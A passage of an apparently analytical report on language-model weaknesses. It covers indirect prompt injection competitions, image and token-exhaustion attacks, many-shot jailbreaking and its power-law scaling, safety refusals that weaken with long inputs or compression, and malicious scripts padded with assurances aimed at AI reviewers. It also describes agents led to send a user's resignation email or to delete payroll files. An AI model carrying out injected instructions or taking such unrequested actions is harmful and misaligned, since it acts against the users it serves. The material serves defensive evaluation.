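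Indirect injection has worked against every model in a large public test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model carried it out and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user. A deployer who waits for complaints may therefore never hear of such an attack.

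The competitors knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Competitors also found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families. This suggests a common weakness more than separate bugs, although competitors could reuse on one model what had worked on another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

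### Misleading images

A user can upload a misleading picture, and an outsider can place one where a model will process it. A photograph of a lemon with a "lime" label on it might lead a model to identify the fruit as a lime. Other attacks change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Words inside a picture can also act as instructions, because the model converts the picture into numbers that it processes together with the text.

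The explanations for text attacks probably also apply to images. Tiny changes to pixels may break a visual regularity the model relies on, and a forbidden request inside a picture may get past refusal training that consisted mostly of text. Iyer and colleagues use the second explanation in their classification, which treats attacks through images and sound as ways around safety measures designed only for text. Their category for small changes to images covers 126 separate attacks, so a card that reports only "tested with altered images" gives readers very little information.

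Anthropic tested attacks on models that operate a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The attacks were instructions that the model came across while it worked. With extended thinking and without added safeguards, attackers succeeded in one scenario against Opus 5 and seven against Opus 4.8. The test did not measure how often a doctored photograph leads to a wrong description, so a developer whose product reads X-rays or photographs of damage would need a different test.

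### Inputs that waste computation

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and how much they write depends on the input. An attacker can exploit this to run up a deployer's bill or slow the service for other customers. Suppose an attacker puts a difficult logic puzzle on a restaurant's web page, and a user asks an assistant for the opening hours. The assistant works through the puzzle before giving the correct hours.

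*OverThink* (2025) measured attacks of this type, which put decoy problems in outside content without changing the expected answer. The attacks increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and by up to 12.7 times for coding agents. An accuracy test would miss even the largest increases because the answers are still correct.

The user can also write a problem that makes the model reason at needless length, for example by asking how long a train journey takes and giving only the departure time. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes an automated search for problems with disrupted logic, which lengthened output by up to 26.1 times on a standard set of maths questions. Inputs developed on a small model also worked against large commercial ones, so an attacker needs little compute to prepare them.

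These attacks exaggerate reasoning models' existing tendency to reason longer than necessary. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), such models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. One plausible reason is that training rewards correct answers more than short ones, so it penalizes extra reasoning only slightly and doesn't teach models when to give up on unanswerable questions. The measurements of longer output don't test this explanation.

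Developers who rely on public benchmarks won't find this weakness. Iyer and colleagues checked six, and none covered attacks that disrupt a service. *OverThink* found injection detectors, filters and paraphrasing largely ineffective as defenses. A deployer can cap the tokens spent on each request, which limits the bill but also cuts off responses to honest users with hard problems. To choose a sensible cap, the deployer needs to know how many tokens the model uses on ordinary tasks and under attack.

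### Can developers solve prompt injection inside the model?

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He compared it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects data. Programmers can rule this out by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. Developers can train it to prioritize some text, mark which text is data or try to detect attacks, but each method adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

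David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. Ordinary software should therefore limit what the model can do. When a model reads an email from a stranger, for instance, it should have no more power than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

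Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the company's own browser agent. It called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI has a browser agent to sell. An agent can encounter hostile text in almost any email, calendar invitation or web page, and attackers adapt. OpenAI's automated attacker had planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The company still expected to reduce the risk by finding such attacks first and training against them.

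The case for optimism rests on test results from 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited the Opus 5 card, which reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. As the article explains, that result required two added safeguards, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attackers broke 11 scenarios when the model used extended thinking. The result therefore applies to a model with protective software around it, which is close to what David C recommends, and it can't show that anyone has solved the problem inside the model.

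Although no attack succeeded against the protected product in the 129 scenarios, the true share of breakable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3% (roughly 3 divided by 129, at 95% confidence) if those scenarios were a random sample. They weren't, because Anthropic chose them for the quality of their attacks, and future attackers won't keep to the same list. In Anthropic's coding test, where attackers had 200 attempts per scenario, they broke 4 of 40 scenarios even with the scanning safeguard on.

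The better evidence that the model itself has improved is that attacks succeeded in 81 browser scenarios against Opus 4.8 but only 11 against Opus 5, both without added safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model. On a different test in the Opus 5 card, which used human-written indirect injections, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The two tests count different things and can't be compared directly, but resistance to one attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

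Ye and colleagues expect this. They think current defences mostly produce models that have memorised what known attacks look like, rather than models that recognise where text came from and would therefore ignore new attacks too. The steep fall in the success of fake-reasoning attacks after OpenAI's training is compatible with either explanation. To decide between them, testers would need attacks unlike anything in the model's training. OpenAI says its continued search keeps finding new attacks that break existing models.

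*ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's design instead, giving each token one of two internal representations depending on whether the application has labelled it as instruction or data. An attacker who controls only the wording can't change that label. The proposal weakens David C's premise that the technology makes no such distinction, and in the paper's tests it increased resistance to injection without making the model less useful. It still offers less than a database does, because the model has to learn how to use the label and can get it wrong.

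A perfect barrier against instructions in outside content might not be desirable. People ask agents to follow the installation steps on a web page or deal with the requests in an inbox, and an agent that ignored all such instructions couldn't do either job. An agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

Low attack success rates don't refute David C's claim, which is about guarantees, but they do change how much damage a deployer should expect. Anthropic puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 at 0.2% on the indirect injection test, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. At that rate, an attacker who emails 10,000 assistants once each would succeed about 20 times. A deployer who can't accept 20 leaks has to restrict what the assistant can access.

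## How long inputs make models fail

A model can fail on a long input that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a law firm gives an assistant a case file of 300,000 tokens. The assistant may overlook a date in the middle of the file, or report the date of a similar letter instead. It may find the right date and still miscalculate the deadline. It may lose track of which of six amendments is in force, or ignore an instruction from the start of the session. The software may also drop that instruction when it shortens the history to save space. These failures need different remedies, though the firm will probably describe them all as the assistant getting worse with long files. For example, repeating an important passage at the end of the input can help a model that misses it in the middle, but it won't help the model keep track of amendments.

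### Facts in the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions from several documents used information in the middle of the input less than information near either end. Accuracy plotted against position is therefore roughly U-shaped, and researchers call the effect "lost in the middle". The models of that year are now out of date, so anyone writing a model card needs to know how much of the effect remains in newer models.

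In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from five Chinese developers, including four recent flagship models. They placed school maths problems at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated news and encyclopaedia text.

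With worked solutions as filler, three of the four new models did about equally well at 64,000 tokens whether the problems were in the middle of the input or at the end. The fourth, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% of the problems at the end and 68% of those in the middle, while Xiaomi's older MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% and 8%. With unsolved problems as filler, all four new models lost between 16 and 56 percentage points in the middle, depending on the model and the length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68% at only 8,000 tokens.

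A model surrounded by unsolved problems may solve the wrong one. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to some filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. When the researchers repeated the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within four points of their usual score for problems at the end, so they could still solve it. The experiment therefore measures confusion between tasks as well as the effect of position. It used only 50 problems per condition, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. It included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

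The position of information in a long input seems to matter less when the model only has to look it up. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes tests in which 18 models had to find one sentence placed at 11 different positions in a long text, and position made no notable difference. A good lookup result therefore doesn't rule out position effects on harder tasks.

### Similar but wrong passages

Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages for a model, so it profits if developers believe that sending the model everything works badly. But it published its code, and its lookup tests kept the question and answer the same at every length and changed only the amount of filler. Harder questions at greater lengths, a common flaw in such tests, therefore can't explain a drop in accuracy.

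In one test, the model had to report the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate. Some versions of the text also contained one or four distractors, such as advice from a professor or the worst advice from the same classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. Real archives contain many such near matches, including old drafts, superseded price lists and letters to people with the same surname.

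The models also failed in different ways. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. A deployer can pass an "answer not found" to a person, but a confident mistake will probably go unchecked. An accuracy score counts both as failures, so a card should report the two separately.

Chroma also found that, on average, models did better when it shuffled the filler's sentences than when it left the original essays and papers intact. It suggests that the structure of a text may influence attention, but it didn't test this explanation. A test padded with shuffled text may therefore give a model a higher score than it would get on real documents.

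Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about chat histories, both with the complete history (about 113,000 tokens) and with an extract (about 300 tokens) containing only what the question required. Every model did better on the extracts. For example, when asked about two gardening dates, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history didn't contain them, although it did. The comparison resembles a deployer's choice between sending everything and searching for relevant passages first. However, it overstates the benefit of searching, because Chroma used data in which the right passages were already labelled, and a real search will sometimes miss them. The full histories also contained distractors, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of length.

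### Losses from length alone

To isolate the effect of input length, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian et al., 2025) adds filler to short problems that most models solve. The facts come at the beginning of the input, the filler in the middle and the question at the end. In a separate run, two small open models had to copy out the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without an error, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

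A model may copy a passage on request without using all of it to solve the problem, so the researchers made the filler less and less distracting. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler in Llama-3.1-8B and the similarly small Mistral-7B, so the models couldn't attend to it. The models had only the facts and the question to work with, as in the short version, but processed them as if they were up to 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's score fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school maths and from 57.3% to 7.3% on coding. Mistral lost 15.1 points on maths and 7.9 on coding.

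Larger commercial models generally did better with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths. The paper's figures for Claude are hard to trust because two different tasks have identical results, and the table and text name different versions of the model. Outsiders can't repeat the most informative test on closed models because it requires masking the input inside the model. Length alone clearly hurt the two small models, but how much it hurts current commercial models is uncertain.

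Easy questions may not reveal the effect at all. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026) put 15,000 words of irrelevant text before 200 general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98% for Llama-3.1-70B, a difference of one question, and from 99% to 97.5% for Qwen1.5-14B. The models could answer these questions from memory, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that depend on the input. On a sample of five questions, Llama took about eight times as long to answer with the extra text.

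As a remedy, Du and colleagues also tried asking the model to copy out the relevant facts first, then giving it those facts and the question in a new, short input. On school maths with about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral's score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a public test of long inputs. The method depends on the model copying the right passages, which is easy when they are all in one place and much harder in a real case file.

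### Why length causes losses

One explanation is that irrelevant text dilutes attention. The attention weights, which add up to 1, come from a relevance score s for each token:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all n tokens)

Suppose one relevant token scores higher than the other n − 1 tokens by a margin Δ, and the others all have the same score. The relevant token's weight is then:

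e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 8, e^Δ is about 2,981. The relevant token gets about 75% of the attention when n is 1,000, 23% when n is 10,000 and 3% when n is 100,000. Its score is the same in each case, but the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens grows with n. For the relevant token to keep its 75% share at 100,000 tokens, the margin Δ would have to rise from 8 to about 12.6.

The same calculation may explain why distractors do so much harm. A distractor token that scores as high as the relevant one receives as much attention as 2,981 irrelevant tokens combined. In the 1,000-token example, replacing one irrelevant token with such a distractor cuts the relevant token's share of attention from 75% to 43%.

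A real model can do much better than this example. It has many attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights that work in parallel, and one of them may learn to give the needed token a far larger margin. Most irrelevant tokens may score well below average and so get little weight. A model also has many layers, so an early layer can copy the needed information to a position near the question, where later layers can pick it up. Even a weight of 3% may be enough if the contributions of the other tokens largely cancel out. The calculation shows what a model has to overcome as its input grows, but it can't be used to predict the accuracy of any particular model.

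Dilution can't explain the losses with masked filler either, because masked tokens receive no attention. The remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question. Attention alone captures little about word order, so developers add position encodings, numbers that represent where each token is or how far apart two tokens are. A model trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens has never processed two tokens 100,000 apart. Developers can rescale the encodings for longer inputs, as Chroma did to run Qwen models at up to 131,072 tokens, but the model may still handle the new distances badly.

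In the masking experiment, however, the distances were well within Llama's advertised range of 128,000 tokens. A more likely cause is that such distances were rare in training. Most texts are short, and even in a long book a model can usually predict the next word from the last few pages, so it gets few examples that require connecting distant passages. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) supports this explanation. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B was at first weak at retrieving facts from the middle of inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but it improved as its developers trained it on more long texts.

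Researchers disagree about where the U shape comes from. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that it exists before training. Early tokens can influence every token after them, and the last token has a direct path through the layers to the output, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Untrained versions of two model designs showed the U shape with and without a common type of position encoding. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead attributes the shape to the demands of training, where some tasks require recall from anywhere in a text, which favours the beginning, and others mostly require recall of what came last.

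Both accounts may be partly right. The design may create a bias that training then strengthens or weakens. The improvement in Hunyuan-A13B suggests that training can remove much of this bias, as do the newer models that solved problems equally well in the middle and at the end of the input.

### Keeping track of many changes

A coding agent may need to know what a file contains after two hundred edits, when no single passage in its input contains the answer. It has to work out the current state from a starting state and a series of changes, which researchers call state tracking. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared state tracking with recall, where the answer appears in the text, across 30 models.

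One task involves 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls hidden under them. The input lists a long series of cup swaps, and the model must then say where the balls on a particular table ended up. A patient person with pen and paper could get every answer right. In other tasks, the model must follow orders in a simulated market or write out lines of a real program after a long series of edits.

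Recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while state tracking got worse. At 512,000 tokens, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at recall. But on the cups, the market orders and a similar task with piles of coins, they often did no better than a simple guessing rule. The researchers had told the models not to rely on code. A deployed agent that can write a short program to keep count may do much better, so a card should state whether the model had tools in such a test.

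Longer inputs in these tasks also contain more changes, so the decline doesn't come from length alone. Small error rates compound over many changes, as they do in multi-step maths problems. A model that handles each change correctly 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will be right only about 37% of the time after 1,000 changes, even if length has no effect on any single step. For a deployer with a long-running agent, the combined effect of length and number of changes is still the relevant one, since longer sessions usually bring more changes.

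*LEAPS* also includes tasks in which the model has to learn a pattern from examples, such as a chess player's style from past games. More examples should make most of these tasks easier. Some models improved at first, but scores generally fell at the longest inputs because the added length hurt the models more than the extra examples helped.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Qwen3.5-35B, a reasoning model, tracked state better than its base version (the model before it was trained to be an assistant) on inputs of 8,000 tokens, but worse on inputs of 16,000 or more. It often worked through the swaps one at a time and reached its output limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit on reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it again to 32,000 made little difference.

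### Instructions and requests spread over a session

An instruction can be easy to find in the input and still have no effect on what the model does. CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can use rules and facts they have just been given. Experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them. The material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented product, was unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

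These rates are low partly because a solution fails if it misses even one of a task's requirements, which average 16.6 per task. But a missed requirement can be serious. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery of hazardous goods from a manual. It correctly refused to use a command that the manual didn't contain, but it left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or destination.

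Between 55% and 66% of failed solutions, depending on the model, ignored something in the material, at least 60% misused the material, and many did both. Between 33% and 46% broke instructions about the format of the answer.

CL-bench is weaker evidence about length. Its inputs average 10,400 tokens, so most of these failures happened in fairly short inputs. All the models solved fewer tasks as inputs grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's score dropped by over 20 points between the shortest and longest groups. But tasks with longer inputs may also be harder, and the paper's longest group, 120,000 tokens and above, is inconsistent with its stated maximum of 65,000.

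In a conversation, the request itself may arrive in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Only later does the user mention how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how many melt. Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in parts. (The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39% and one of its figures as 35%, so anyone who quotes it should say which measure they mean.)

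This loss appeared even in conversations of two turns, so long inputs didn't cause it. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it. Their best attempts at each task were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. A deployer who tests each conversation only once may therefore see a good result that the next customer won't get.

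*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users may have made the loss look larger than it is, because they never corrected the model's wrong assumptions as a real customer might. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clear recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and Hayashi expect that the simulation understated the loss, because the simulated users always supplied all the necessary information in the end and rarely strayed from the subject. Only tests with real users can settle which effect is larger. A deployer can reduce the risk with little effort by having the software restate the whole request before the model gives its final answer.

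### Summaries that replace the history

An agent that works for hours will eventually fill its context window. Software often has a model summarise the earlier part of the session, then replaces that part with the summary. The shorter input should reduce the losses from length and distractors, but the summary can omit something the agent will need later.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared drive but not to touch the payroll folder. Three hours later, the software has replaced that request with the summary "user wants old files removed", and the agent deletes old payroll files. Even a model with perfect recall would have done the same, because the exception is no longer in its input. If the software later summarises the summary, more detail may be lost, and none of it can be recovered unless the software has kept the original.

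Like an automatic summary, the remedy that Du and colleagues tested replaces a long text with a short one, but the model was given the question before it selected what to keep. An agent's summary has to serve questions that haven't been asked yet, so good results from that remedy don't show that automatic summaries are safe. The tests by Chroma and by Yen and colleagues don't show this either, because they left the complete input in place. A developer who recommends automatic summaries should test them directly, for example by giving an agent a restriction early on, forcing several summaries and checking whether it still obeys. Deployers can protect the most important restrictions by keeping them in the system instructions, which the software sends again in full with every request.

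### What newer models have improved

Newer models have become much better at finding a fact in a long text. *LEAPS* reports recall and state tracking separately, and its results show that state tracking has improved little by comparison. The table gives recall as a percentage and state tracking as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths.

| Model | Recall at 8,000 tokens | Recall at 128,000 | State tracking at 8,000 | State tracking at 128,000 |
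|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 99.9% | 37.8% | 0.51 | −0.45 |
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 99.2% | 98.4% | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B-Instruct | 100.0% | 99.1% | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Simple guessing rules | – | – | −0.16 | −0.40 |

The older Llama model still recalled 97.9% at 64,000 tokens, and its recall collapsed only when the input filled its context window, so part of the improvement comes from larger windows. Gemma 4 has almost perfect recall at 128,000 tokens, but at that length it tracks state slightly worse than guessing would.

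Progress with position effects is uneven, since the newer models in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues still lost many points among unsolved problems. A later version can also be worse at following supplied material. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of CL-bench tasks, 5.6 percentage points less than GPT-5.1. The main results on distractors and on requests revealed over several turns come from 2025 models, so it is unknown how much current models lose in those cases.

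The leading commercial models track state much better than the open ones, but their scores also fall as inputs get longer. At 8,000 tokens, the five that Yen and colleagues tested scored between 1.92 and 2.07. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.28, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.82 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52. A deployer who compared them only on short inputs would have seen almost no difference between them.

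## Attacks and safety failures that grow with input length

Suppose a developer finds that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in short chats and correctly answers 95% of harmless questions about long files. Neither result measures how often the model refuses a harmful request that comes after 200,000 tokens of other text. The length may weaken the refusal, give an attacker room for a method that wouldn't fit in a short prompt, or hide malicious material where the model misses it.

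### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that became practical when context windows grew. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant helps with forbidden requests, then adds a real request at the end. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper behind the post, found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law. If P(n) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, then on average:

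−log P(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

C reflects how unlikely the reply is at the start, α reflects how quickly further examples make it more likely, and K limits how likely it can become. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5, K is zero and the probability is 0.01% after four examples. It is then 1% after 16 examples, 10% after 64 and 32% after 256. A developer who stopped at 16 would see about one success in a hundred attempts and might call the model safe. The researchers could detect the trend earlier because they measured the probabilities directly, and these start to rise long before an attack succeeds. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B.

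Anil and colleagues also found power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. This suggests that the attack exploits a general ability, so developers may struggle to block it without damaging that ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer examples before they failed. Ordinary safety training made the attack harder at the start but did not reduce α. In the invented example, an attacker can offset training that doubles C by using four times as many examples. The longest attacks in one test ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful replies was still rising at that length. A window of a million tokens fits prompts about 14 times as long.

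Anthropic briefed other developers before it published the attack. Training its model to refuse such prompts only delayed the failure. Software that classified and modified prompts before the model received them worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. ChatGPT and claude.ai did not let users insert invented conversation history, but the API did. A deployer whose software accepts the history from a customer's browser and forwards it to the API lets that customer insert invented history too.

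In a later study, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens and found that total input length affected attack success more than the number of examples did. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened safety at least as much as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler had a similar effect, which learning from bad examples can't explain. But the main experiments also included an instruction meant to undermine refusals, so the filler may have weakened the models' resistance to that instruction. With an ordinary safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the input approached its maximum length. With the hostile instructions, success rose, fell and then rose again as inputs grew, so a test at only two lengths could have missed the worst range.

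### Refusals among harmless text

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the inputs of four agents with harmless text, up to 200,000 tokens in most runs. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools, and chose the easiest version of each task so that difficulty would be unlikely to cause failures. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the main text gives half the starting rate.

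GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so it did not simply become safer. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, a tenth of its advertised window. An agent that fails at harmless tasks does little harm because it completes few tasks of any kind. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the completion rate on similar harmless tasks.

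GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also got worse faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. In a working agent, the extra text usually comes after the task, because tool results pile up after the user's request. In a small share of refusals, the agent had begun the task before it stopped. Testers should therefore record when a refusal happens, since an agent might send the first of three emails before refusing.

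These results come from 44 tasks, so a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The researchers also accessed the models through outside services, whose own filters may have caused some refusals. The study is good evidence that input length can raise or lower refusal rates, but deployers can't use its figures as rates for their own products.

Long documents about a sensitive subject can weaken safe behaviour more than neutral padding does. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on risky instructions, both alone and with a related document, in 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded safely 89.9% of the time without the document and 77.7% with it, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 13.4%. Llama-3.1-8B was the second safest of eight open models on the instructions alone but the second least safe with documents, so the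 short-prompt results would have misled a deployer choosing a model for long documents.

The method exaggerates these drops. When a document was included, a case counted as safe only if the model responded safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after. A model that is safe 80% of the time in each position could score as low as 60%, even if length had no effect. This scoring rule can't account for a fall from 74.2% to 13.4%, but it could account for about 10 of the 12 points that Claude 3.5 Haiku lost.

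Some methods that developers use to shorten long inputs also weaken refusals. One method uses a separate encoder to turn the text into a much shorter sequence of numbers for the model. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), this cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 37%. With a different encoder, refusals by the older Llama-2-7B fell from 97% to 86%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero. These are small models, and the result may not apply when inputs are shortened by written summaries, but developers who add compression should repeat their refusal tests with it switched on.

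### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages.

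Two months later, OpenAI had built a set of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. Its blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day about the same update, gives safety scores by subject but none for long conversations. A deployer who read only the card would have missed the figure that addressed the August warning.

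By May 2026 the multi-turn tests had appeared in a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated users who react to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The model's replies complied with policy 99.9% of the time in conversations about mental health, 96.3% in those about emotional reliance and 91.3% in those about self-harm. OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

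The score is calculated per reply, not per conversation. If each reply had an independent 91.3% chance of complying, only about 40% of ten-reply conversations would be free of violations. The true share may be much higher because failures probably cluster in certain conversations, but the card doesn't include it. It also doesn't give separate scores for early and late replies, which a deployer would need to judge whether safeguards still weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks that adapt over several turns and reported that the model did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, although it called the results "directional rather than definitive".

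Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a deployer would treat those two cases very differently.

OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to another. Without them, a user could reveal a dangerous intention in one chat and ask for help with it in the next, where the model would have no sign of the danger. OpenAI describes the notes as a ChatGPT feature, so deployers who use the API may not have them.

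A conversation with many turns isn't necessarily long in tokens. Forty short messages may take up only 4,000 tokens, while a single message with an attached archive can take up 400,000. A slightly unsafe reply also stays in the input and can make the next reply worse. Testing a model on one padded message therefore doesn't show how it will behave over forty short turns, or vice versa.

### Malicious code in large files

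An attacker can also use length to hide harmful content from a model that is checking for it. Cloudflare (2026) tested whether seven unnamed models could recognise 100 scripts it had already confirmed were malicious or abusive. Cloudflare hosts scripts for its customers and uses automated checks to find harmful ones. It began the study after its threat researchers found a script with thousands of lines telling AI reviewers that the code was safe.

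In 18,400 calls, the models detected nearly all the malicious scripts in files under 500 KB, but only 12–18% of those in files over 3 MB. The false claims of safety had a smaller effect. When these claims made up less than 1% of a file, average detection was 53%, compared with 67% without them. When they made up more than a quarter of the file, detection reached 99%, presumably because so many assurances looked suspicious.

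The 12–18% figure combines two failures. Some of the code may not have fitted in the context window, so the model never received it. In other cases the whole file fitted, but the model missed a few malicious lines among the legitimate code. At about four characters per token, a 3 MB file is roughly 750,000 tokens and a 500 KB file is 125,000. A 200,000-token window can hold the smaller file but not the larger one, however well the model reads code.

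If a file exceeds the model's context window, a deployer can use ordinary software to split it or mark it as unchecked. If the file fits but the model misses what it was asked to find, the deployer needs a better model or a different way of searching. A developer who reports detection results should therefore give the share of files that exceeded the window, then the detection rate for the rest. Window limits also affect safeguards. If the filter that checks an input has a smaller window than the model it protects, an attacker can place an instruction where the model will process it but the filter won't.

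Cloudflare sells security services and benefits if customers worry about such attacks, though this result also exposes a weakness in the kind of check it runs. The missing model names are a larger problem, because a deployer can't tell which products the result covers. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so a model that flagged every file would have scored 100%. Large files may also differ from small ones in other ways, since many large files contain entire software libraries. A cleaner experiment would place the same malicious lines in files of several sizes.

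### Whether long-context ability and safety move together

Developers could do much less testing if models that handle long inputs well also stayed safe on them. There is some reason to expect this, because a model has to detect a harmful request before it can refuse it, and a model that keeps track of a conversation is more likely to detect a warning sign from an hour earlier.

The opposite expectation is also reasonable. A harmful answer to a request spread across a long text requires two steps:

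P(harmful answer) = P(works out the request) × P(complies, having worked it out)

Suppose a model understands half of such requests and complies with 60% of those, so it gives a harmful answer 30% of the time. Its successor understands 95% and complies with 40% of those, so it gives a harmful answer 38% of the time, even though it refuses a larger share of the requests it understands.

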